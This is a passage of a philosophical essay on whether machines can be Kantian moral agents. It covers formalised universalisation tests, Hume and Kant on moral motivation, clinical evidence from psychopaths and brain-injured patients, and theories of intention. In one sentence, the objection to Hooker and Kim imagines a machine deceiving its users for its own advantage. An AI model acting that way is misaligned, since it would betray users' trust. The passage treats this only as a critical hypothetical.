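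Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that the quantifiers "every" and "there is" cannot express this. Olson plans to add others, such as "few" and "most". If people believed promises as long as most were sincere, one lie would do no damage and the universal law would matter again. This repair is sensible, but it requires the logic to handle exceptions, as Powers foresaw.

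Another difficulty is deciding which background facts to include. Suppose Karli decides to earn her travel money by working overtime, and one of the background facts is that Paula, who also wants to travel, sells her car instead. The universal version of Karli's maxim is that everyone who wills travel money works overtime. This contradicts the fact about Paula, so working overtime fails the test as written. To avoid this, somebody has to remove the facts about how people behave while keeping the facts about how trust and money work. Powers's third design, belief revision, addresses this sort of choice.

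Olson also assumes that some other process has formulated the maxim, and concedes that its wording can decide the verdict. If the murder maxim reads "I will destroy a collection of cells", which is a true description of killing someone, it may pass.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, encountered the same problem with a different design. Singh added the Formula of Universal Law to Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs, and included circumstances as well as acts and purposes in the maxims. The system can draw some fine distinctions. It forbids lies, because their purpose requires somebody to believe them, but permits jokes, which can amuse without deceiving anyone. It also permits lying to a murderer who hides his intentions while asking where his victim is. But once maxims mention circumstances, a person can tailor them to pass the test. Singh's example is a man who makes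 it his maxim to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. This maxim passes, presumably because too few people have that name for their lies to damage trust. Olson leaves circumstances out for this reason, and so loses the distinctions that depend on them. Singh leaves turning real situations into maxims to future work.

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) gives the best answer to tailoring, which is to require a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasons. For example, an ambulance driver with no patient aboard might turn on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Such occasions are rare, so the plan looks harmless even if every driver adopts it. But if he would do the same when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he wants to be on time. If every driver used the siren for that reason, the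 city would crack down and the plan would fail.

This makes the right description depend on what the agent is acting on, which is better than listing permitted circumstances, but it requires an agent that acts for reasons. When a researcher types Karli's maxim into a theorem prover, nothing about the prover makes "murder" a better description than "destroying cells", because the prover is not acting on either.

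### Deriving what somebody wills

Line 7 of the proof is a statement about Karli's will. A program can derive it without willing anything, just as a historian can work out what Napoleon intended at Waterloo without intending it. If the formula named the program instead of Karli, the program would still only be deriving a statement, this time about itself. Olson's logic would even count against that statement, because if whoever wills is alive, a program that is not alive wills nothing.

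Singh's formal definition of willing captures a regularity in behaviour but leaves out the will, the capacity to set oneself to act on a principle. Under the definition, an agent wills a maxim if it performs the maxim's act in every possible situation where the maxim's circumstances hold. A perfectly reliable thermostat meets this condition because it turns on the heating whenever the room is cold. A woman who resolves to be honest but lies once under pressure fails it, even if she has struggled for years to keep her resolution.

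A program that checks maxims could still help a designer or an undecided person, and Sanwoolu argues that an AI system can follow the categorical imperative without being a moral agent in Kant's sense. Singh envisages a larger "ethics engine", in which one component turns a situation into a maxim and another turns the verdict into a prescription for action. If the second component only printed the prescription, the machine would do nothing, like the being at the pond.

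### The case that coherent reasons are enough

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, give the most ambitious argument that a machine needs only reason. They argue that behaviour is autonomous action if the agent's reasons can explain it, and that reasons can explain behaviour only if they are coherent. On their view, ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent. They conclude that autonomous action cannot be unethical, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical.

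Hooker and Kim begin by contrasting hiccuping with holding one's breath to stop the hiccups. Both have physical causes, but only the second can also be explained by the person's reasons. Since the same behavior can have both kinds of explanation, a machine's circuits need not prevent it from acting. Reasons are also universal, in that anyone who takes certain considerations to justify an act must accept that they justify it for everyone in the same position. Suppose a man lies whenever deception is convenient. If everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies, and his reason for lying would disappear. Hooker and Kim conclude that his reasoning contradicts itself.

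Their principle permits some lies, despite Kant's reputation for rigidity. For example, employees in the building where Anne Frank was hiding told the Nazi police that they did not know where she was. If everyone with the same reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but the answers still would not reveal the hiding place. The lie would still achieve its purpose, so it is permissible.

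Hooker and Kim think a truly autonomous machine would have to form its own plans, give reasons for its acts, and run thought experiments about what would happen if everyone acted likewise. In their view, it would not need feelings or sympathy, and a separate will would add nothing. The being at the pond is not autonomous by this standard, because its excellent reasons for wading in do not explain anything it does. Neither is a program that only derives verdicts. In their 2018 paper, they treated the human programmer as the agent and did not regard machines as agents in the full sense. A year later, they still called building the necessary properties into a machine an extremely daunting challenge.

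The argument is weak because it needs "coherent" to mean two different things. Hooker and Kim accept that an agent's reasons need not be good or convincing, only coherent enough to explain the behaviour. A shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants one and nobody is looking has reasons that are easy to understand. But his plan would fail if everyone adopted it, because shops would lock their watches away. Hooker and Kim must therefore deny that his reasons explain the theft. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) accept a similar conclusion in *Taking Principles Seriously* when they say that an unethical action plan is "strictly speaking, not an action plan".

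This brings back Reinhold's problem, since it is hard to blame a thief for a theft that is not an action. It also makes the claim about machines less reassuring. If a machine deceived its users for its own advantage, Hooker and Kim could say that it was not truly autonomous, but the users would be no safer.

Innocent plans can also fail the test. A commuter leaves home at six because the roads are empty then, but if everyone who wanted an empty road did the same, the roads would be full. A defender of the test can redescribe her plan as leaving whenever the roads are quietest, which everyone could adopt. But her original reason already explained why she left at six, so a reason can explain an action without being as coherent as morality requires.

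Hooker and Kim could reply that the thief must regard his reasons as justifying theft for everyone. But he might agree that anyone in his position would have just as good a reason to steal, and still count on most people not doing it. He contradicts himself only if he must also will that everyone act as he does. That requirement is Kant's moral law, which the argument was supposed to derive from the bare idea of acting for reasons. Kant's calculator, which pursues its satisfactions efficiently and never suspects that there is a moral law, would also have reasons that explain what it does.

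### Recognising persons

Kim and colleagues give these ideas a formal version in which logic and observation have separate jobs. Logic turns each plan into a "test proposition", and observation determines whether the proposition is true. For the theft of the watch, the proposition is:

◇ₐP(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C stands for wanting an item on display and being able to get away with stealing it, and A stands for stealing it. The arrow ⇒ means that the agent takes C to justify A, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". The whole formula means that the thief can rationally believe he could still get away with the theft if everyone adopted his plan. Logic cannot settle whether that is true, but a survey of shop owners might. Kim and colleagues want to use data only for factual questions like this one, because what people do or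 approve of does not establish what they ought to do.

They add two more principles. The first requires the agent to choose a plan that it can rationally expect to produce the most utility among those that pass the other tests. The second forbids plans that the agent must believe will interfere with someone else's ethical plan without that person's informed consent. The second principle still allows some coercion. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car she has not seen, a bystander may pull her back, because her plan was to cross if no car was coming.

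McDonald thinks that these principles forbid too much in some cases and too little in others. If two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, the one who takes it thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong. A world in which nobody helps anybody is possible, so the maxim of never helping passes the first test. Kant objected that nobody could rationally will such a world, and Olson's rule that whoever wills is alive is one way to supply the missing contradiction. McDonald also doubted in 2022 that machines could judge what it is rational to believe or could imagine a world in which everyone steals. That doubt is less plausible now that language models routinely discuss such questions.

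McDonald's main objection concerns persons. Kant also held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and McDonald describes two agreements that pass all three tests but seem to violate this rule. In one, buyers of a self-driving car accept that it will lock them in unless they are about to do whatever benefits the most people. In the other, everyone agrees that when a crash is unavoidable, cars may swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save the people inside. McDonald argues that seeing what is wrong with these agreements requires ethical insight into what a person is and when using someone becomes merely using them. Perfect object recognition could separate humans from everything else, but "person" in the moral sense is not a biological category. Philosophers have defined it by self-government, by desires about one's own desires, and by responsiveness to reasons, and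 Peter Singer applies it to some animals but not to some humans. If McDonald is right, "this is a person" cannot be a plain fact that we observe and then reason from, because it already contains a moral judgment.

The two agreements are weaker evidence than the point about classification. They depend on the intuition that consent does not excuse the treatment, and Hooker and Kim distrust moral intuitions, which they consider inconsistent and responsive to irrelevant details. Part of the idea of using somebody as a means can also be formalised. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) does this with a model of which acts cause which results, though Olson objects that its verdicts depend on an informal and subjective notion of affect. Hooker and Kim might try to identify persons formally as well, as beings that have action plans.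 But a newborn has no plans to interfere with, so the autonomy principle would not protect it, and its interests would count only as part of total utility.

McDonald's objection therefore shows that moral judgment requires more than these principles and observation. It does not show that a moral agent needs a will, because the missing insight is itself a way of judging. A program with that insight could recognise the child in the pond as a person whose life matters, and might still output only the statement that somebody ought to wade in.

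## How a moral judgment becomes a motive

Most people who make a moral judgment are motivated to act on it. A woman who concludes that she ought to wade in feels at least some pull towards the water, and the pull fades if she finds out that the child is only playing. Other conclusions motivate only alongside something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which moves a patient to take the drug only if she also wants to get better or thinks that she ought to. The being at the pond seems to hold its moral judgment the way most of us hold beliefs about antibiotics. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sincerely make a moral judgment without being motivated by it, and about whether reasoning could supply the missing motive.

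### Hume's case against reason

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He divides reasoning into two kinds. The first traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debt, and he uses the addition only to work out how much to pay. The second discovers causes and effects. A man may infer that there is water behind the barn, but this won't move him to go there unless he wants water. In both cases a passion, Hume's word for a desire or emotion, supplies the impulse, and reasoning directs it.

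Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He adds that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false, and reason has nothing in it to correct. On his view, we call a desire unreasonable only when it depends on a mistake, as when someone wants a fruit because they wrongly believe it tastes good, or chooses means that won't work. A person who makes no such mistake could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason.

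Later in the *Treatise*, Hume applies this to morality. He argues that moral beliefs influence what people do and that reason alone cannot, so the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. If he is right, the being at the pond lacks a passion such as benevolence, and more reasoning will not give it one.

One objection is that people often act on principle while feeling very little. Hume answers that some passions are calm. Benevolence and the general desire for good cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason, and what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a Humean can always suppose that a calm passion was at work. Hume's argument also depends on a narrow definition of reason. In a later restatement, he says he means reason "in a strict sense", as the judgment of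 truth and falsehood, and Kant would deny that this is all reason does.

Modern Humeans also argue that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires lead people to change the world to fit them. If a woman believes that her fence is white and sees that it is green, she should give up the belief. If she wants it to be white, she can keep the desire and paint the fence. It seems, then, that no single mental state could be both a belief and a desire. The philosopher Margaret Little replied that one state could be both if it had two objects. A kind person might be in a state that is both a belief that this suffering ought to stop and a desire that it stop. Her reply shows that such a state is conceivable, but not that anyone has ever been in one.

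Kantians need not claim that people act without wanting anything, since on Herman's reading of Kant a principle can produce a desire. According to a review of R. Jay Wallace's *Normativity and the Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the real disagreement is over what Wallace calls the "desire-out, desire-in" principle, which holds that every desire traces back to some basic desire that reasons do not explain. Kantians reject that principle without denying that the rescuer wants to save the child. Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols have argued that the science of motivation suits Hume or Aristotle better than Kant, because cognitive states do not seem to control moral behaviour independently of desire. But finding a desire at work in the brain does not tell us whether a judgment produced it, which weakens their argument.

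### Respect as reason's own motive

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant accepts that human beings need a motive that works on feeling, and argues that reason produces one. All inclinations rest on feeling, so whatever blocks them must also affect feeling. The moral law limits self-love to what is compatible with duty, and it "strikes down" self-conceit, the tendency to treat one's own wishes as laws for everyone. Both effects hurt, but removing an obstacle to an activity also furthers that activity, so the humiliation has a positive side, which Kant calls respect for the law. He thinks we can know without consulting experience that any being with inclinations who is aware of the moral law must feel this respect.

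Kant describes a man of high rank who meets a humble, plain man more upright than himself. However proudly he behaves, he cannot help feeling respect, because the other man's conduct proves that people can obey the moral law he has been neglecting.

According to Kurak's *Causation in Moral Judgment* (2011), Hume thinks feeling causes moral judgment, while Kant thinks moral judgment causes feeling. Kurak's example is the band on the *Titanic*, which went on playing as the ship sank. On Hume's account, the musicians' benevolence outweighed their fear. On Kant's, recognising their duty pained them, because they wanted to live, and also gave them respect for the moral law. The example doesn't decide between the theories, because the band would have looked the same to an observer either way. Kurak also reports Kant's deeper objection, that feeling cannot give duty its authority. If an act were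 wrong only because people felt it was wrong, it would stop being wrong when they stopped feeling that way, but duty is supposed to bind people whatever they feel.

This is a good objection to Hume's account of what makes acts wrong, but a Humean might accept it and still doubt that reason moves people. Kant concedes that human reason cannot explain how a law can directly determine a will, and says he will describe only the effect the law has on the mind. But Hume's challenge was to explain how reason could have any such effect.

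It is also unclear whether the feeling of respect is what moves a person to act. Sargentis (2012), in *Moral Motivation in Kant*, notes that Kant presents respect as both affective and intellectual, which has led to two opposed readings. Tizzard (2017), in *Sense-Dependent Rationalism*, calls them intellectualist and affectivist. Intellectualists hold that recognising the law's authority is enough to move the will, and that the feeling accompanies this recognition. Affectivists hold that human beings act because of the feeling. Kant's text supports both readings, since he says that the law must determine the will directly and also that the feeling serves as a motive. If the intellectualists are right, a being might act from duty without feeling anything.

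### Whether a sincere judgment must motivate

Philosophers today usually debate whether anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have at least some motivation to do it. Internalists hold that they must, though fear, laziness or depression may overcome that motivation. Externalists hold that a judgment motivates people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be good. They accept that nearly everyone may have this desire, but think a person could lack it and still judge sincerely.

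Internalism and Hume's theory together have a surprising consequence, which the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau set out as an argument:

1. Whoever sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs alone neither motivate nor produce anything that does.
3. Therefore moral judgments are not beliefs.

People who think moral judgments are beliefs that can be true usually reject one of the premises. Externalists reject the first, and can say that the being at the pond believes it ought to wade in but doesn't care. Those who reject the second, such as Kantians, can say that the belief should have moved the being to act and that something in its practical thinking has failed. If both premises are true, the being hasn't made a moral judgment and has only produced the sentence "I ought to wade in."

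Michael Smith defended internalism by pointing out that people's motives tend to change when their moral judgments do. If an opponent of abortion becomes convinced that it is permissible, we expect her to stop joining protests outside clinics. Smith thought externalists could explain this only by attributing to her a general desire to do whatever is right. But then a good person would help her friends only because helping is right, and Smith called that kind of motive a fetish. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answered that a desire to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for other people, and that a wish to help may begin as part of that desire and later continue without it. This seems correct, since someone may first visit a lonely neighbour out of duty and end up going because she likes him.

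The hardest case for internalists is the amoralist, who makes moral judgments and is indifferent to them. Internalists often say that such a person is insincere or merely reports what others call wrong, but that doesn't explain every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for the sick and poor for twenty years and then decides that she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to continue, but the thought no longer moves her, and she is neither depressed nor confused. Some internalists now require only that related judgments motivate, such as those she made in the past. Jon Tresan has considered a version that requires only that moral beliefs motivate people in the believer's community. On this version, even the being at the pond might make real moral judgments if it lived among people whom such judgments move. This form of internalism is so weak that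 it no longer implies that a particular person who makes a moral judgment has any motive to act on it.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz cites as evidence a study in which participants read about two marijuana smokers. One says that smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no guilt and doesn't mind when others smoke it. The other says that it isn't wrong but feels guilty and disapproves of people who do it. Most participants thought that only the second smoker really considered smoking marijuana wrong. This shows that people treat emotion as a sign of what someone sincerely thinks, which is sensible when words and feelings conflict, but it does not show that moral judgment is impossible without emotion.

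### Patients who know what to do

Some people with brain injuries resemble the being at the pond more closely. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. His scores on intelligence tests remained well above average, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported in 1991 that he still did well on tests of moral reasoning and social knowledge.

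In 2003 Roskies argued that patients with such damage are a "walking counterexample" to internalism. According to Roskies, they reason normally about moral questions and reach normal conclusions, but do not reliably act on them. They also lack the small change in the skin's electrical conductance that most people show when they see something emotionally charged. Roskies took this as evidence that their judgments come without motivation.

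Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggested that the patients either have some motivation or use moral words only to report what other people think. The skin response is an indirect measure of motivation, since a person can be calm and still want to do something. The patients' judgments may also be abnormal. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with ventromedial damage were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save several.

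Another difficulty is that EVR's trouble was not limited to moral matters. He could spend hours deciding where to eat. If such patients have trouble turning any conclusion into action, their moral lapses are weak evidence about moral judgment in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that age at injury also matters, since people injured early in life may become violent, while those injured as adults generally do not. Perhaps the adults' moral judgments still restrain them, or perhaps they have kept their old habits. Roskies conceded in 2007 that the best-designed tests of these patients had yet to be done.

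### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, deceit and a lack of remorse. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders, and healthy people of similar age and the same sex. In each dilemma, harming someone would produce a greater benefit. All three groups thought the harm less permissible when it required physical contact, and the psychopaths' answers followed the same pattern as the others'. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal emotional processing to judge such dilemmas, and that psychopaths have moral knowledge but do not care about it.

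However, the dilemmas measured only judgment. The claim that psychopaths don't care comes from what researchers know about their conduct and emotions outside the experiment. Finding no difference between groups is weaker evidence than finding one, because a test may be too crude to detect a difference that exists.

Later research mostly confirms that any difference in judgment is small. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that studies of explicit moral judgment had found no consistent deficit in psychopaths. A meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. Samantha Fede and colleagues scanned the brains of around 250 imprisoned men while they made moral judgments. The Psychonomic Society's article on that work, *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*,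 calls the evidence mixed but says that psychopaths very often classify acts such as theft and charity just as other people do. The most relevant study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013), found that people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in what they chose, but not in what they judged acceptable.

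Some researchers think the dilemmas miss the real deficit in psychopathy. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study by James Blair, in which psychopathic patients had trouble telling moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. In its study, psychopathic traits did affect moral judgment when participants answered separate questions about physical harm and emotional distress. The participants came from the general community, so the result may not apply to offenders with severe psychopathy.

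*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an experiment in which American online workers read a set of dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found each act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The paper reports that psychopathic traits were associated with differences in both people's own standards and their understanding of society's. This complicates the slogan that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. A man who finds theft acceptable but knows that society condemns it has a correct belief about other people's moral judgments, and isn't ignoring one of his own.

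Moral judgments can also motivate people to different degrees. In 2016 the psychologists Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies of moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. It correlated with moral behaviour at about 0.22, so it accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Even this modest correlation may not mean that caring about being good makes people act well, because people who act well may come to think of themselves as good.

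The clinical evidence gives externalists some support, since many people who act callously can still say what is wrong. Internalists can always reply that such people do not fully understand or mean what they say. To test that reply, researchers would need a measure of sincerity that does not depend on whether the person acts on the judgment, and they do not yet have an uncontroversial one.

### Schönecker's argument about machines

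The philosopher Dieter Schönecker uses Kant's account of respect to argue that practical reason cannot be artificial. He does so in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He thinks that Kant's view of freedom already rules out artificial practical reason, but he wants an argument that starts from feeling. In outline:

1. For beings with inclinations, the moral law is a command.
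2. Such beings know that the command binds them only through the feeling of respect.
3. Computers have no feelings.
4. So computers cannot know that the moral law binds them, and therefore have no practical reason.

Schönecker defines practical reason as a power to know and will the good, not just to work out what to do. He grants that a computer might test maxims for contradictions, as Olson's and Singh's systems do. In his view, we know through reason what the moral law requires, and through respect that we really must do it. Kant says that we cannot prove that the law is binding, and that we are simply conscious of it. Schönecker takes this consciousness to be a feeling, and quotes a footnote from the *Groundwork*: "What I immediately recognize as a law for me, I cognize with respect".

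The second premise is open to doubt even as a reading of Kant. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that respect does not serve for judging actions or as the foundation of the law, but "merely as a motive". Schönecker can accept this, because he doesn't claim that the law's validity depends on the feeling. But Kant also calls respect an effect of the consciousness of the moral law. If someone must be conscious of the law before she can respect it, the feeling can hardly be how she first learns that the law binds her. Schönecker might answer that the two arrive together, as a burn and the awareness of being burned do. That is possible, but Kant's causal language better fits the reading that consciousness of the law comes first.

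Schönecker supports the third premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like, so the physical facts apparently left something out. Schönecker argues that physical facts also leave out feelings, and that we can know everything about how a computer works without finding any feeling there.

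However, the same is true of a brain. If physical knowledge leaves out what experience is like, a complete description of Mary's neurons won't reveal her feelings either, though she has them. Jackson's argument, if it works, shows that feeling is more than physical facts, but not which physical things have feelings. Schönecker sees part of the difficulty and admits that if minds evolved out of matter, one could arise from a computer. He thinks this very unlikely because a computer is primitive compared with a brain, and says we have no more reason to credit a computer with a mind than to credit a sewing machine with one. That comparison was always weak, and it is weaker still for AI models with billions of adjustable connections, although complexity alone doesn't prove that anything feels. The third premise is thus a judgment of probability, which can't support the conclusion that practical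 reason *cannot* be artificial.

Schönecker also says that a computer with feelings would still lack respect, because respect comes from reason, and reason is not a natural thing. If so, the argument now depends on Kant's claim that reason lies outside nature, and no longer on whether computers can have feelings. Anyone who accepts Kant's claim about human beings must explain why such a reason could work through a brain but not through a computer.

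Another problem comes from Kant's idea of a holy will, which never wants anything contrary to the moral law. Kant says that we cannot attribute respect to a supreme being, or to any being without sensibility, the capacity to be affected through sense and feeling. A holy being therefore has practical reason without feeling respect, so practical reason as such does not require that feeling. Schönecker answers that holy beings have wills and computers do not, because willing is always directed at something and computational states are not about anything. He adds that this is highly disputed. His answer is also a separate argument that does not depend on feeling.

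Kant attributes respect to "every finite rational being", not only to humans. He explains that creatures always have desires that may conflict with duty, because they depend on things they need. He does not consider a being that is finite, in that it can make mistakes and run out of power, but has no sensibility. A machine might be such a being. It would then have no self-conceit for the law to humble, so respect as Kant describes it would have no function. If the machine did have goals that could compete with the law, it would need something to restrain them.

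Whether a substitute for respect must be felt depends on which role of respect it has to fill. As a motive, respect arises from a grasp of the moral law, weakens opposing wishes and helps the person adopt the law as her maxim. An unfelt state could apparently do all of this. LIDA's designers, for instance, already use "feelings" for internal states that need not involve experience. Schönecker is right that a feeling must be felt, but a substitute for respect need not be a feeling if it has the same effects.

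Schönecker's argument is stronger if respect is a way of knowing. Perhaps a being that has never felt bound by a duty cannot understand what "must" means, just as Mary did not know what red looks like before she saw it. But a colour-blind driver can know that the traffic light is red and that he must stop, without experiencing red. Schönecker could reply that the driver depends on people who can see the colour, and that a machine which learned of its duties only from people who feel them would be taking its law from others, which Kant calls heteronomy. This reply works only if there is no other way to gain the knowledge. Kant's holy will knows the good without feeling respect, which suggests that there is another way.

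## Forming an intention and keeping to it

A woman can judge that she ought to wade in, and feel drawn towards the water, without having decided to go. Deciding gives her an intention, a settled commitment to act. The philosopher Derek Parfit separated the questions "What ought I to do?" and "What shall I do?", and in *Intellectual Isolation* Fix also quotes Gary Watson's remark that practical thought "involves making up my mind twice". The being at the pond has made up its mind only about what it ought to do.

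Sometimes a person has to decide when her reasons favour neither option. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A walker who reaches a fork between two equally good paths has no reason to judge that she should go left, but she goes left anyway. People can also decide against their judgment, as when a smoker concludes that she ought to quit but decides to keep smoking.

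Donald Davidson tried to close this gap by identifying an intention with an unconditional judgment that the action is desirable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, the philosopher Michael Bratman objected that this judgment is either too strong or too weak. If it ranks the action above every alternative, the walker can never choose a path. If it ranks the action no lower than any alternative, she may intend to take both paths while knowing she can't take both.

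Fix is doubtful that such cases reveal two separate capacities. He prefers Kant's view that the human will is practical reason, because nobody could act from practical reason's conclusions if it only described our reasons, as a belief describes a tree. The cases are compatible with Kant's view, since one capacity might both rank options and settle on one. But they show that ranking and settling are different tasks, and anyone who builds an agent has to provide for both.

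### Plans

Bratman developed the best-known account of what an intention adds. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gives two reasons why people decide in advance instead of waiting until the moment of action and then doing whatever seems best. Deliberation takes time, which is often short when the moment comes, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

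Bratman's example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having settled that, he has to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. His other intentions rule out some options. He plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and compares only the cab and the bus. If he settles on a cab at six, then at six he will normally try to take one. Desires work differently. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman points out that he can, without being irrational, want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but that it would be irrational to intend both.

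An intention must also resist reconsideration, or it would be useless for planning. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre, and on the way he learns of a string quartet concert. He might choose the concert if he deliberated again, but the gain might be too small to justify the effort. In that case, he can reasonably go to the theatre anyway. People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, which Bratman counts as reasonable if they serve the person's rational desires well enough in the long run.

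This seems to mean following rules even when breaking them would plainly be better. Bratman therefore limits it to cases in which the person does not deliberate about whether to reconsider, though he conjectures that an unlimited version might suit the design of an artificial planner. Restricting what can prompt reconsideration also carries a moral risk. A woman hurrying to catch a train has good reason not to keep rethinking her journey, but if only news about trains could make her reconsider, she would walk past a drowning child.

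### Intending and foreseeing

Bratman also used the planning theory to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his case of two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by bombing a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant. He knows the bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about this but concluded that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend it.

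The roles of intention in planning explain the difference. If a troop movement would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, it would conflict with Terror Bomber's plan but not with Strategic Bomber's. If the children survived the raid, Terror Bomber would have reason to try again. McMahan reports Jonathan Bennett's objection that Terror Bomber only needs the civilians to appear dead until the government surrenders, so perhaps he does not intend their deaths either. A planning theorist can answer that he does intend them if he plans to make the civilians appear dead by killing them, since killing them is then his means.

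The case counts against the closure rule in Olson's logic, by which whoever wills something also wills everything it implies. Let s be Strategic Bomber:

Bombed(plant) → Dead(children)

Wills(s, Bombed(plant)) → Wills(s, Dead(children))

The second line follows from the first by the rule. Olson argues that anyone who is committed to a result and knows what it entails is also committed to what it entails. But Strategic Bomber isn't committed to the deaths in Bratman's sense, because he doesn't plan around them or try to bring them about. The rule also doesn't mention knowledge, so it implies that even a pilot who had never heard of the school would will the deaths.

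The rule is more plausible as an account of choice. In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom (2015) describes Bratman's view that a person chooses a whole scenario, including its unwanted effects, but may intend only part of it. Rozeboom's example is a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. If he decides on the interview and treats leaving the child as something he merely predicts, he hasn't fully settled what to do. Rozeboom objects that Bratman explains why intentions leave out such effects only for people who have a policy against intending them, when people without such a policy can leave them out too. Rozeboom proposes instead that someone weighing an option already has a provisional intention to take it for a particular end, on condition that she decides to.

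Karli's false promise still fails without closure. Bratman requires intentions to be consistent with beliefs. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, and Karli knew that nobody believed them, she couldn't rationally intend to get the money by making one.

Strategic Bomber is still answerable for the deaths, because people can do things intentionally that they don't intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man employed to pump water into a house who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, though he intends only to pump. In Bratman's example, an ambidextrous player aims at targets in two video games at once, knowing that the machines will let him hit only one. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit it, because he aimed at both targets in the same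 way and so would also have intended to hit the other, and he knows he can't hit both. Bratman concludes that responsibility can affect which acts we call intentional without changing our account of what the agent intended.

### A formal account of commitment

Computer scientists have turned much of this theory into logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out principles that "provide specifications for artificial agents". They build intention out of belief and choice, by way of a persistent goal. In a simplified version of the notation that Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) use in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, agent x has a persistent goal that p when three conditions hold:

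- CHOOSE(x, LATER p): in every future that x chooses, p comes true later.
- BEL(x, ¬p): x believes that p is not true yet.
- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, NEVER p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p)): before x drops the goal, x comes to believe that p is true or that it never will be. The symbol ∨ means "or".

To intend an act is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it:

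INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

P-GOAL means "has the persistent goal that", the question mark tests whether the belief holds, and the semicolon means "and then". The belief is included to exclude accidents. Roderick Chisholm imagined a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him. The thought unnerves him so badly that he loses control of the car and kills someone in the road, who turns out to be his uncle. He has brought about the death he wanted, but not in the way he intended. The same conclusion follows from Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending a result, which contains a similar condition.

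Suppose the being at the pond has the persistent goal that the child be out of the water. It can drop the goal only if it believes that the child is safe or beyond saving, not because the water is cold. But the computer scientist Munindar Singh noticed that a persistent goal doesn't require the agent to act. Under the theory's assumptions, if the agent judges correctly whether the goal has come about and never concludes that it is impossible, the goal must eventually come true even if the agent does nothing. Creel and colleagues fix this by assuming that agents do not put things off forever, so a commitment they keep must at some point become an intention to act now, which the being lacks.

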